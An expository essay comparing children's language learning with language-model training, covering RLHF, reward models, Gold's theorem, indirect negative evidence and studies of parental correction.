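# What sparse evaluative feedback can and cannot teach a learner

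## Examples, corrections and evaluations: the kinds of evidence a learner gets

Language learners learn from examples of how other people use the language and from other people's reactions to their own attempts. Psychologists and linguists have argued since the 1960s over how much these reactions add to what children learn from examples. There is now a similar argument about language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text and then adjust using a much smaller amount of human judgement.

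A small child says, "Need some milk." The parent answers, "Hm?", and the child tries again, "I need some milk." The cognitive scientist Abdellah Fourtassi uses this exchange as a case study in *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* and labels its parts: an omitted subject, a request for clarification and a repair. Similarly, a language model writes two replies to the same question, a rater picks the second, and the developers train the model so that replies like it become more likely. Neither the parent nor the rater explains what was wrong with the first attempt.

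### Kinds of evidence

Positive evidence consists of examples of what is acceptable, such as the sentences a child hears or the text a model trains on. Negative evidence is information that something is not acceptable. It can be direct, such as the correction "we don't say that", or indirect, as when a learner infers that a form is unacceptable because it never appears where they would expect it.

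Evaluative feedback indicates how good an attempt was, but not what a better one would be. A correction responds to an error by marking it, supplying the right form, or doing both. An important kind of correction in research on children is the recast, in which an adult repeats the child's faulty utterance in corrected form ("You need some milk?"). A demonstration shows how to do something, whether or not the learner has tried it. *Pragmatic Modelling in Language Learning* (2026), a study of how children learn to ask and answer questions, draws this distinction within caregivers' behaviour, counting reformulating or affirming the child's words as instruction, and exemplifying or modelling adult usage as demonstration.

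Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with trial and reward, separates instructive from evaluative feedback. Purely instructive feedback gives the correct action, regardless of what the learner did. When feedback is purely evaluative, the learner finds out how good its own action was but not whether a better one was available, so it has to explore. The standard toy problem is a slot machine whose levers pay out at different average rates. In a textbook simulation of 2,000 ten-lever problems, a learner that always pulled the lever with the best record so far found the best lever in only about a third of them. In the rest, the best lever paid out poorly on early pulls and the learner never went back to it.

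| Signal | Was something wrong? | Where? | What to do instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example heard or read | No verdict on any attempt | No | Shows one acceptable form |
| "Hm?" | Perhaps | No | No |
| Preference between two replies | Only that one is worse than the other | No | Only as far as the better reply shows it |
| Automatic check of a final answer | Yes | No | No |
| Recast | Implied | Yes, if the learner compares the two versions | Yes |
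| Demonstration | No verdict on any attempt | No | Shows one good answer |

A parent's "Hm?" may not signal an error, because parents also say it when they can't hear a child who is mumbling or when a kettle is boiling. Adults also drop subjects in casual speech, so "Need some milk" is not clearly an error. When a rater chooses between two answers, the chosen one need not be right, as Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Both answers may be wrong, or both correct, and the rater still picks one.

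### Credit assignment, and two ways for feedback to be sparse

A learner who knows that an attempt went badly still has to work out which part of it was to blame. Marvin Minsky described this problem, called credit assignment, for computers in 1961. A machine that Donald Michie built in the same period to play tic-tac-toe illustrates it. Michie used one matchbox for each board position and filled it with beads whose colours stood for moves. Drawing a bead at random from the box gave the machine's move. For every move the machine had made in a game, Michie added beads to the matching box after a win and removed them after a loss, so a blunder in a winning game gained beads along with the good moves. Blunders could become rarer only over many games, because they led to losses more often than wins.

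Children face a worse version of this problem. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, stress that a caregiver reacts to the whole utterance without showing where the error is. The error may not even be grammatical, because the child may have mispronounced a word or used one that does not fit what the two of them are looking at.

A language model usually gets one score for a complete reply, which can run to hundreds of words. If the reply contains a sound argument and an invented citation, a high score makes both more likely. A process reward model gives finer feedback by scoring each step in a chain of reasoning, but people or another system must first label steps as right or wrong. An outcome reward model can also produce a score at every point in the text, but in training every point gets the same label, based on whether the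 final answer is correct. As Lambert notes, it therefore does not capture errors in the reasoning itself.

"Sparse" can mean that there are few signals. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents on people's comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. One of their aims was to ask for as few comparisons as possible. According to a survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), this approach needs feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions.

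"Sparse" can also mean that each signal carries little information. A choice between two replies holds at most one bit, so 100,000 choices hold at most 12.5 kilobytes, roughly a few pages of plain text. Finer judgements are often discarded before training. In Anthropic's early work, raters marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but the developers trained only on which reply each rater preferred. Feedback can also be infrequent and still carry a lot of information, as when a teacher writes one long critique a month.

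### How developers train a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Repeating this step produces a passage.

A language model is first trained to predict text. At each point in a text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. Because the probabilities must sum to one, this also lowers the probability of the alternatives, so a form becomes steadily less likely if it repeatedly doesn't appear where it could have. The resulting base model has learned only from examples, none of which was a response to its own output.

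A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Developers therefore train it next on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, using the same method of prediction. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose three-step recipe became standard, used about 10,000 demonstrations, by Lambert's account. The later Tülu 3 recipe used about a million, most of them written by other models.

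Then raters compare replies. People find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts at this stage. But no team of raters could judge every reply the model will write during the rest of its training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It is typically a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number.

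The Bradley-Terry formula connects those numbers to choices. It gives each reply a positive strength p, and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at A's share of the total:

P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), allows the score r to take any value, negative ones included. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) then gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

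If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss, −log P(chosen over rejected). The loss is 0.69 for a pair with equal scores, 0.05 for a pair ranked correctly by three points, and 3.05 for a pair ranked wrongly by three points, so confident mistakes produce the largest corrections.

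The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no predicted choice. The scale therefore has no natural zero and no score below which a reply counts as bad.

Reinforcement learning is the final stage. The model writes replies to a set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the replies, and an algorithm shifts probability towards those that score well. The algorithm tries to maximise

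average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is calculated by dividing each reply's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, taking the natural logarithm, and averaging over the replies that the trained model writes. A reply that has become twice as likely contributes 0.69. The developers choose β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began, which strongly affects what this stage can teach. The whole procedure, from comparisons through reward model to reinforcement learning, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

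Some tasks don't need raters. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the recipe mentioned above, introduced "verifiable rewards". It kept the objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the output. The function gives a fixed reward if, say, the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, and nothing otherwise. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual loop: draw a question, have the model write several solutions, score each 1 or 0, and make the passing solutions more likely and the failing ones less likely.

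A verifiable reward scores each solution on its own, while a preference compares solutions with each other. Six wrong solutions all score 0, whereas a rater shown any two of them would normally pick one as better. The check is also easy to repeat, so a learner can get many signals, though each is only a yes or no. But coverage is limited, since no simple program can check whether a reply was tactful, and a check of the final answer passes a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

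By 2026, according to Lambert, leading models go through many rounds of training, and developers spend far more computing power on reinforcement learning than they used to. Several developers train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. Models still get few human judgements compared with the amount of text they are trained on, but it is no longer clear that they get few rewards.

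### Knowledge, or choice among things already known

The parent's "Hm?" did not contain the word "I". The child supplied it at once, so must already have known it. Likewise, the model had written the reply that the rater preferred. In both cases the learner produced the better form, and the feedback only favoured it.

That makes the role of feedback look modest, but the exchange can be read another way. A child learning English may for a while treat subjects as optional, as they are in Italian. Fourtassi suggests that negative input can help such a child abandon the ungrammatical option. If so, the child learns something new about what English rules out. This raises the question of whether feedback changes what the learner knows or which parts of that knowledge the learner acts on, which linguists would call a question about competence and performance.

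Measurements of language models are ambiguous in the same way. In *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025) tested davinci, an OpenAI base model, and text-davinci-003, a related model trained with RLHF. They gave both models openings such as "The dog with the cats" and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. People often make mistakes on these sentences because the nearer noun is plural. The base model was right on 97% of sentences of this type and the RLHF model on 28%. Across nine sentence types, the correlation with human accuracy was −0.04 for the base model and 0.86 for the RLHF model.

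Raters probably did not erase the rule of agreement from the model. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues think RLHF amplifies tendencies already latent in the base model, and they find it striking that comparatively little feedback could partly override what the model had learned from trillions of tokens. The result is preliminary. They can say only that RLHF is "seemingly" the main difference between the two models, and the standard recipe would also have added demonstrations. A change in outputs also cannot show, by itself, what happened to the knowledge behind them.

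### Where the child and the model part ways

Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues call RLHF "idealized language feedback", a simplified model of the feedback children get from the people around them. Children and language models trained with RLHF differ in several ways, which limits what a result about one can show about the other.

The most obvious difference between language models and children is the amount of input. Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, a little over half of it apparently natural language. A child who heard 30,000 words a day would need about half a million years to match that half. If feedback then adds little to such a model's grammar, the model may have already learned most of what it could from examples. Researchers can narrow the gap in input by using small models. Liu and colleagues train theirs on at most 10 million words of speech addressed to children.

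The order of training is harder to fix. Models, including the small child-like ones, normally get nearly all their examples first and their feedback afterwards. Children get both together. They start talking with very little grammar, so the reactions they get can affect a system that is still developing. Even if late feedback only rearranges a trained model's existing habits, it doesn't follow that early feedback has the same limited effect on a two-year-old.

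Children can also use what they see around them as evidence of what words mean. Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Language Learning from Situated Communicative Interactions*, give the example of a child who hears "bear-gone" just as a favourite stuffed animal disappears, and who can guess at the meaning with no prior knowledge of language. A model trained only on text can't see the events that words describe, but it has read many descriptions of things disappearing before it receives any feedback.

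Parents and professional raters also have different motives for giving feedback. When a child wants milk, the parent wants to know what the child wants. Nikolaus and Fourtassi, in *Communicative Feedback in language acquisition* (2023), trace this kind of feedback to both sides' effort to understand each other, so a "Hm?" can carry information about grammar without anyone intending to teach it. A child who gets a blank look can rephrase the request and see whether the parent brings the milk. A professional rater follows written instructions about what to prefer and has no stake in the conversation. The rater's judgement reaches the model only through the reward model, which is an estimate of what raters would choose.

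## What can be learned from examples alone

Children and language models both get many more examples than reactions to their own attempts, so it matters how much they can learn from examples alone. According to a well-known argument in linguistics, a child can't fully learn English this way. The psychologist Martin Braine drew attention to the difficulty in 1971, and the linguist C. L. Baker stated it in its best-known form in 1979.

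### The no-negative-evidence argument

English speakers say both "John told Bill the story" and "John told the story to Bill". A child who hears enough pairs like this may conclude that all such verbs allow both orders, and say "John donated the museum the painting". Adults don't say this, and the child has to find that out somehow. The argument runs as follows:

1. Learners overgeneralise. At some point a child's grammar allows everything that English allows, and more besides.
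2. Examples never contradict a grammar that is too broad.
3. Nobody reliably corrects children's grammar.
4. Children nevertheless end up speaking English.
5. So something in the learner must restrict its guesses.

The second premise rests on the fact that a child whose grammar is too narrow will sooner or later hear a sentence that doesn't fit it, whereas everything adults say fits a grammar that is too broad. The third premise is a factual claim that researchers dispute.

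Many linguists go further and conclude that the restriction is innate and specific to language. The philosopher Kent Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out this reasoning and finds gaps in it. Recognizing the problem doesn't require a belief in innate grammar. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2004), in *Clarifying the logical problem of language acquisition*, points out that Braine firmly opposed the idea. Pinker describes the problem simply as the question of how anyone gets from a finite sample of sentences to the infinite set that makes up a language.

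### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold gave the second premise a mathematical form. Gold treated a language as a set of strings and learning as a game. An opponent picks one language from a collection that the learner knows, then presents its strings one at a time. The opponent chooses the order and may repeat strings, but must present each one at least once. After every string the learner guesses the language. The learner wins if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes, even if it cannot know that it has won. Gold called this identification in the limit.

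Consider a collection of languages that use only the letter *a*. L1 contains just *a*, L2 contains *a* and *aa*, L3 contains *a*, *aa* and *aaa*, and so on. The collection also includes L∞, which contains every string of *a*'s.

No learner can identify every language in this collection. Suppose the opponent presents *a* over and over. This is a complete presentation of L1, so a successful learner must eventually guess L1. The opponent then starts alternating *a* and *aa*, which fits L2, so the learner must eventually switch to L2. The opponent adds *aaa*, waits for the learner to guess L3, and so on forever. The opponent ends up presenting every string of *a*'s, which makes the whole sequence a complete presentation of L∞. But the learner has changed its guess infinitely many times, so it has failed to identify L∞.

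The learner could avoid this by stopping its switching at some point. But if it settles on L∞ after seeing *aaa*, the opponent never presents anything longer, and the learner fails to identify L3.

If the opponent instead presents every possible string, labelled "in" or "out" of the language, the learner can identify the language using at most one negative example. It guesses L∞ until it meets a string labelled "out". If that string is *aaaaa*, only L1 to L4 remain, and the learner guesses the smallest of them that contains every string labelled "in" so far. Once the longest string in the language has appeared, the guess is right and stays right. If the language is L∞, no string is ever labelled "out", and the first guess was correct.

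In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition for learning from examples alone. Each language L in the collection must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its own strings such that no language in the collection contains the whole set and is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can guess L without risking that the true language is a proper subset of L. L3 has a tell-tale, the single string *aaa*, but L∞ has none, because any finite set of its strings has a longest member, and if that member has n letters, then Ln contains the whole set and is a proper subset of L∞.

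If L∞ is removed, the collection becomes learnable, although it still contains infinitely many languages. The learner succeeds by guessing the smallest language that fits the examples so far. So the restriction in the argument's conclusion could be quite mild, as long as it excludes the right languages.

### What Gold's theorem does not show

The difficulty of learning a collection of languages from examples comes entirely from how the languages overlap. Johnson shows that their complexity has nothing to do with it, although several critics took the theorem to mean that languages are too complex to learn from examples. A collection of one language is trivially learnable, however intricate that language is, because the learner can guess it from the start. A collection of infinitely many languages that share no sentences is also easy, because the first example identifies the language.

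Other critics replied that children have useful biases, such as preferring simpler grammars, or that they notice when an expected sentence does not appear. Johnson answers that Gold's result covers every possible learner, including these. A learner that treats a missing sentence as evidence will still fail on some presentation of some language in the collection.

But Johnson thinks psychologists can learn little from the theorem, because winning Gold's game is so unlike learning a language. Gold's learner must succeed on every presentation, however perverse, but may take any finite amount of time. A child has to succeed only in normal surroundings, within a few years, and may end up with a language that is close to the parents' own. Johnson calls this standard acquirability, and neither standard implies the other. Gold's game becomes almost impossible to win with a deadline, because the opponent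 can do what parents don't and present only sentences that two languages share until time runs out.

Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic. That proof is correct, but calculators still work because the truths they miss don't come up in ordinary use. Gold's theorem also doesn't address innateness, so it can't show that any restriction on the learner is inborn.

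Gold found an exception that depends on how the examples are presented. If a sufficiently simple program produces the sequence of sentences, and the learner answers with a program that lists the language, the learner can identify from examples alone every language in the broadest class Gold considered. Johnson sees no psychological use for this exception, but it raises the question of what a learner can gain from knowing something about how its examples are produced.

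### When silence counts as evidence

A correct sentence can't refute a grammar that is too broad, but it can make that grammar less probable. Suppose one candidate language has 10 sentences, and another has the same 10 plus 90 more. A speaker picks sentences at random from the true language, and the learner hears three, all from the shared 10.

If the smaller language is true, the probability of hearing those three is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a thousand. If the larger one is true, it is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. The three examples favour the smaller language by 1,000 to 1. Under Bayes's rule, the learner multiplies this ratio by the odds it gave beforehand. A learner who started by thinking the larger language 100 times as likely would now favour the smaller one by 10 to 1.

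Psychologists call this the size principle, and some have applied it to how people learn the scope of moral rules. It quantifies indirect negative evidence. Nobody told the learner that the other 90 sentences were wrong, but if those sentences had been allowed, at least one would probably have appeared.

The calculation depends on how the speaker chooses the examples. If a parent picks three sentences because they are short, and would have picked the same three whichever language was true, the ratio is 1 to 1 and the sentences don't help the learner tell which language is true.

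For an infinite language, we also have to assume how often speakers use each sentence, because nobody can pick from infinitely many sentences with equal probability. Suppose that speakers of L∞ say *a* half the time, *aa* a quarter of the time, *aaa* an eighth of the time, and so on. Speakers of L3 use the first three strings in the same proportions, scaled up to sum to 1. A speaker of L∞ produces a string of at most three letters 7/8 of the time, so 20 such strings in a row favour L3 by (8/7)^20, or about 14 to 1, and 100 favour it by about 630,000 to 1. A speaker who chooses at random can't withhold *aaaa* for as long as it takes to fool the learner, as Gold's opponent could.

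J. J. Horning proved in 1969 that learners can, in this probabilistic sense, acquire some kinds of grammar from examples. The learner starts with a prior probability for every grammar and updates it as sentences arrive. In *What can be learned from positive data?*, Nick Chater (2004) describes a more general result due to Ray Solomonoff. An ideal learner finds the shortest description of everything it has heard and uses it to predict what comes next. The sum of its squared errors over an endless stream of sentences is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero. Chater reported that he and Paul Vitányi were extending the approach to judgements of grammaticality and to speech production.

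The result assumes little about the sentences, only that some mixture of computation and chance produces them, but it requires a lot of the learner. No computer can find the shortest description in every case, so real learners can only approximate the ideal one. The result also concerns prediction, whereas Gold required the learner to settle on one grammar. An ideal learner may predict sentences almost perfectly without ever doing so.

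Chater offers a more practical test based on description length. A rule of grammar is worth learning if it shortens the description of the sentences by more bits than it takes to state the rule. Stating that nouns and verbs agree in number might take a few hundred bits. The rule roughly halves the number of possible sentences, so it saves about one bit per sentence. A three-year-old who hears several million sentences a year has had more than enough evidence for it. But a rule that saves one bit in only one of every 10,000 sentences would save a few hundred bits over the same year, which might be fewer than it takes to state the rule.

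### Why nobody says "the asleep man"

English speakers say "the sleepy man" and "the man who is asleep", but they avoid "the asleep man". The same goes for "afraid", "alive" and "afloat". The meanings of these words don't explain the restriction, since "the frightened child" and "the floating ship" are fine.

One proposal is that learners compare how often a combination occurs with how often they would expect it to. The linguist Anatol Stefanowitsch calculated that if "say" could be used in the pattern of "Dad told Sue something nice", it should have appeared there about 44 times in a corpus of 136,551 verbs, but it never did. But this method would also rule out sentences that people accept, such as "The python coughed her back out", because "cough" hardly ever takes an object.

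The linguists Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg argue in *Learning What NOT to Say* (2011) that learners pay attention to competition between forms. If people keep saying "the man who is asleep" where "the asleep man" would have done just as well, a listener can infer that the second form isn't available. They call this inference statistical pre-emption.

To test it, they showed American students pairs of animals on a screen, each with a real or invented adjective beside it, and asked which one had moved. A student could answer "the ablim cow" or "the cow that's ablim". Beforehand, the students watched an experimenter demonstrate the task. In the first experiment, the demonstration contained no adjectives like "asleep". In the second, the experimenter used two invented ones three times each, always in the form "the pig that was ablim". In the third, the experimenter said things like "the hamster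 that's ablim and proud of himself", where the longer form is needed anyway because "the proud of himself hamster" is ungrammatical.

| How often students put the adjective before the noun | Real, like "asleep" | Invented, like "ablim" | Other real | Other invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant demonstration | 20% | 62% | 78% | 88% |
| "The pig that was ablim" | 14% | 24% | 90% | 94% |
| "...ablim and proud of himself" | 31% | 89% | 94% | 99% |

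Six sentences were enough to make students treat the invented adjective "ablim" much like "asleep". The effect spread to two other invented adjectives that the experimenter hadn't used. The students ignored the sentences that had another explanation. Only two of the 61 participants could state the rule afterwards.

But these were adults who already avoided "the asleep man". The experiments show how people extend a restriction they already have, whereas a child must first acquire it. Boyd and Goldberg accept that children would need more input. They cite an experiment by Patricia Brooks and Michael Tomasello with six- and seven-year-olds. Some of the children heard only "The cow is chamming", while others also heard "Ernie's making the cow cham". Those who heard both were less than half as likely to say "Ernie chammed the cow".

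The linguist Charles Yang (2015), in *Negative Knowledge from Positive Evidence*, doubts that children hear the sentences pre-emption requires. In about 180,000 utterances addressed to children, he found only 65 uses of adjectives in clauses like "anything that is sharp", involving 46 different adjectives. Eighteen of the 46 never appeared before a noun in the sample, so a child relying on pre-emption would conclude that they can't. That would be wrong for 12 of them, including "careful". The child would also miss the restriction on nine of the 12 adjectives in the sample that behave like "asleep".

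Yang thinks children learn the restriction from another kind of positive evidence. Words like "asleep" behave like "here" and "out". People say "right here" and "right asleep" but not "right nice", and they don't say "the here delivery". A child who notices the resemblance can extend the restriction to "asleep". Goldberg and Boyd (2015) replied to the critique in *A-adjectives, statistical preemption, and the evidence*, where they described pre-emption in terms of any predicative wording used where the adjective could have come before the noun. Yang's count covers only relative clauses, so it may understate the evidence. The count is still a serious problem for any version of pre-emption that depends on hearing "the cat that is asleep" many times.

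### How "mouses" disappears

Children who say "mouses" eventually stop, usually without explicit correction. Ramscar, Dye and McCauley (2013), in *Error and expectation in language learning*, explain this by failed expectations, using a theory psychologists developed for laboratory animals. In 1968 Robert Rescorla gave two groups of rats the same number of tones followed by shocks. One group also heard extra tones with no shock, and those rats feared the tone less than the others did because they had also learned from the absence of expected shocks.

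Ramscar and colleagues built a model of plural learning on a rule that Rescorla published with Allan Wagner in 1972. The rule adjusts the strength of the link between each cue in a scene and a word:

change in strength = learning rate × (outcome − total strength of the cues present)

The outcome is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the cues in a scene together predict "mice" with a strength of 0.6, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each link then gains 0.04 if the child hears "mice" and loses 0.06 if not.

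A child who sees some mice and hears "mice" could link the word to any of several cues: objects in general, more than one object, something mouse-like, or several mice. All four are present each time, so the child can only separate them through failures, when a cue is present but people say a different word. For example, more than one object is present when people say "cups", and something mouse-like is present when they say "mouse". The links from those cues to "mice" weaken, and the link from several mice remains.

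This also explains the error. Most English plurals end in -s, so a learner soon links "more than one object" with that ending, which makes it more likely to say "mouses". As the more specific link to "mice" strengthens and the general ones weaken, the error disappears. The model's errors rose and fell in this way when Ramscar and colleagues trained it on simplified data, and again when they trained it on the nouns in recorded speech to American children.

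The model also made the odd prediction that practice with regular plurals such as "rats" should make younger children say "mouses" more often and older children say it less. Ramscar and colleagues asked 78 children aged four and six to name pictures, including six with irregular plurals. Some of the children then did a memory task with pictures of regular plurals, answering only "yes" or "no", while the others did the same task with colours. All the children then named the first set of pictures again.

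After the task with regular plurals, the six-year-olds' errors fell from an average of 2.25 out of six to 1.5, and the four-year-olds' errors rose from 2.54 to 3.27. Errors changed little in either group after the colour task. The four-year-olds' result is weaker because, on the plain count of errors, chance alone would produce a change that large in either direction about one time in ten. A second scoring method gave a clearer result. The experiment also covered only a single session, so it supports the mechanism but does not show that the mechanism removes "mouses" over several years.

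### Pinker's reply

Ramscar and colleagues conclude that there is no logical problem in how children stop saying "mouses". Pinker had already responded to similar claims in 2004, in a reply to the psychologist Brian MacWhinney. Infinitely many generalisations fit any finite set of examples, so a learner that picks the right one must already be disposed to prefer it. Pinker therefore argues that conservatism, competition between forms and indirect negative evidence are proposals about what the prior constraints are, rather than alternatives to them.

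The absence of a word from the examples, known as indirect negative evidence, is informative only to a learner who already sorts words into the right categories and checks those categories for gaps. Children never hear "goed" or "wugged", the past tense of the invented verb "wug", but they learn to avoid "goed" and readily produce "wugged".

The same question applies to each of the other mechanisms. Horning's learner starts with a probability for every grammar. A learner who uses pre-emption must recognise when two constructions have the same function. Ramscar and colleagues built the cues and the -s ending into their model of plurals.

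Pinker is right that none of these learners is a blank slate. But by his own account the point holds for every theory of learning, including behaviourism, so it gives no particular support to innate grammar. A preference for short descriptions and a tendency to learn from surprises are both prior constraints, and neither is specific to language. The remaining disagreement is over what kind of constraints children have, and the no-negative-evidence argument can't settle it.

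### Warnings and corrections

Morgan, Bonamo and Travis (1995), in *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence*, argue that correction would help learners get around these constraints less than people think, because Gold's negative examples are unlike anything a parent provides. They call negative evidence corrective if it responds to a learner's error, and cautionary if it comes independently of any error. Gold's labelled strings are cautionary, because the learner finds out that *aaaaa* is "out" whether or not it has ever tried to say *aaaaa*.

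The difference between corrections and cautionary evidence hardly matters for Gold's learner, which has unlimited time to make every mistake and be corrected. Children have only a few years, and a correction comes only after they have acted on a bad hypothesis. Cautionary evidence could in principle steer them away from it in advance, but parents don't produce ungrammatical sentences for their children to avoid.

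Children also make only a tiny fraction of the logically possible errors, so something must be guiding them before any correction arrives. Morgan and colleagues think this guidance comes mostly from internal constraints. They use two mathematical models of grammar learning to illustrate how a learner with more constraints can learn from simpler sentences. The 1973 model used the equivalent of three constraints, but the learner might need sentences with 400,000 levels of clauses inside clauses. The 1980 model used slightly more than 20 constraints, and two levels were enough.

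Language models get some cautionary evidence from their training text, which includes linguistics papers and style guides with sentences marked as bad. The feedback they get in RLHF is mostly corrective, because raters judge replies the model wrote.

### Can examples reveal a model's false statements?

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) applied Gold's game to hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models often produce. They asked whether an automated detector could learn to identify hallucinations from true statements alone.

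In this version of the game, the hidden language is the set of all true statements, and each language in the collection represents one way the world might be. The detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. After each step, it guesses whether the model can produce any false statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct.

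Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can succeed for exactly those collections that a learner can identify in Gold's sense. The strings of *a*'s show why detection can fail. Suppose the model produces every string in L∞. If the truth is L1, some of the model's outputs are false, so if an opponent keeps presenting *a*, the detector must eventually guess "false outputs". The opponent then adds *aa* and waits for the same guess, then adds *aaa*, and so on. Over the whole infinite sequence, the opponent presents every string in L∞, so the model's outputs are all true, but the detector guesses "false outputs" infinitely many times.

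The general proof shows that a method for either task, identifying the true language or detecting false outputs, can be used to do the other. A detector that can identify the true language checks each of the model's outputs against it. Conversely, a learner with a working detector runs it on each candidate language as if that language were a model's output. The learner uses the examples to eliminate candidates that leave out something true and the detector to eliminate those that include something false, then guesses the first candidate left.

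Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the collection containing the set of multiples of 1, the set of multiples of 2, the set of multiples of 3 and so on. Their example is wrong, though the error doesn't affect their theorem. The collection is learnable because a learner that always guesses the multiples of the smallest number seen so far is right once the smallest number in the target set has appeared.

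With labelled false statements, detection is possible for every countable collection. The detector guesses "no false outputs" until it finds a statement that is labelled false and that the model would produce, then switches its guess to "false outputs". This works because every false statement eventually appears with its label. The detector relies on an expert to label one of the model's false outputs, and never learns what makes a statement true. It can't distinguish a truthful model from one whose false outputs haven't yet appeared among the labelled examples. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs and whether it can cope with mistaken ones.

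Johnson's objection to Gold also applies here, since real text doesn't come from an opponent trying to fool the detector. Karbasi and colleagues reply that their results also hold when the examples are random. This is consistent with the size principle, which requires the learner to know roughly how often each sentence should occur. Without that knowledge, a learner can't distinguish a language with no long strings from one where they are extremely rare.

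Producing true statements is easier than checking them. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that, for any countable collection of infinite languages, a learner given only examples can eventually produce new, correct strings indefinitely. According to *Why Code, Why Now* (2026), this is possible because a generator only has to stay inside some safe, infinite part of the language, whereas identifying the language means finding its whole boundary. The safe part may be narrow, and Karbasi and colleagues note that generating a broad range of correct strings is harder, and in some versions of the problem as hard as identification.

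Feedback can also help with generation. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025), a paper on noise, loss and feedback, proves that a generator with unlimited feedback on whether strings belong to the language can succeed on some collections of languages where every generator without feedback fails. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result implies that all such collections are uncountable.

Karbasi and colleagues see their second theorem as support for RLHF. The support is indirect, because their detector needs an expert to mark particular statements as untrue, and a preference between two replies doesn't show which statements are untrue.

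## Whether children are corrected and whether they use it

The no-negative-evidence argument assumes that nobody reliably corrects children's grammar. Psychologists have tested this by recording families at home. Recordings of what parents say can show whether correction is available, but not whether children notice it, whether it helps them, or whether they would have learned the same thing without it.

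### What parents react to

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon published a study of three American children, known in the literature as Adam, Eve and Sarah. They compared the sentences that drew explicit approval ("That's right") with those that drew disapproval ("That's wrong"). The parents approved of ungrammatical sentences about as readily as grammatical ones, but they cared whether what the child said was true. When Eve said, "Mama isn't boy, he a girl", the reply was "That's right." When Adam said, grammatically, that Walt Disney aired on Tuesday, his mother disagreed because it aired on another day. Brown and Hanlon noted the paradox that children raised this way usually become adults who speak grammatically but are not especially truthful.

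They also checked whether parents misunderstood ungrammatical sentences more often than grammatical ones, which would have given children a practical reason to improve. They found no difference.

Parents sometimes correct grammar outright. David McNeill reported in 1966 that a child said, "Nobody don't like me", and the mother told the child to say "nobody likes me". They repeated this exchange eight times. The mother then asked the child to listen carefully, and the child answered, "Oh! Nobody don't likes me." The child had noticed the added "s" but not the missing "don't". This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates credit assignment well, because the child still had not worked out which word was wrong after eight repetitions and a model answer.

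In the 1980s several teams looked for subtler signals. Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984), in *Brown & Hanlon revisited*, studied 40 mother-child pairs, ten at each age from two to five. Explicit approval was again unrelated to grammar. But the mothers of two-year-olds repeated their children's ungrammatical sentences more often than the grammatical ones, counting expansions and corrections as well as exact echoes.

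Demetras, Post and Snow (1986), who studied four mothers and their two-year-olds, and Bohannon and Stanowicz (1988) also found that parents tend to reply differently to correct and incorrect sentences. When a child says "See ball", the parent is more likely to reply with a fuller version, such as "See the ball". When the child gets the sentence right, the parent is more likely to repeat it exactly or carry on with the conversation. Bohannon and Stanowicz concluded that if such replies count as correction, many of the innate constraints that linguists had proposed would be unnecessary.

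Later studies disagree about how common these replies are. Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark (2003) followed five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two French, and found that parents reworded almost half of their errors. For the largest sample, in *Of Mouses and Mans*, Waller, Yurovsky and Nozari (2024) searched recorded conversations in British and North American English for irregular plurals such as "mice" and "feet". Children aged up to four produced 2,418 of these plurals while talking with parents or grandparents, and got 197 wrong. Adults replied to 50 of the errors with a different form of the word.

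| Study | Errors counted | Share that adults reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Bohannon and Stanowicz | Ungrammatical sentences | 15% |
| Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues | Two-year-olds' ungrammatical sentences | 21%, including exact repetitions |
| Waller and colleagues | Plurals such as "mouses" | 25% |
| Morgan and colleagues | Missing "a" or "the" | 35–41% of replies, depending on the child |
| Morgan and colleagues | Questions such as "What that can do?" | 6–26% of replies, depending on the child |
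| Chouinard and Clark | Errors of all kinds | Almost half |

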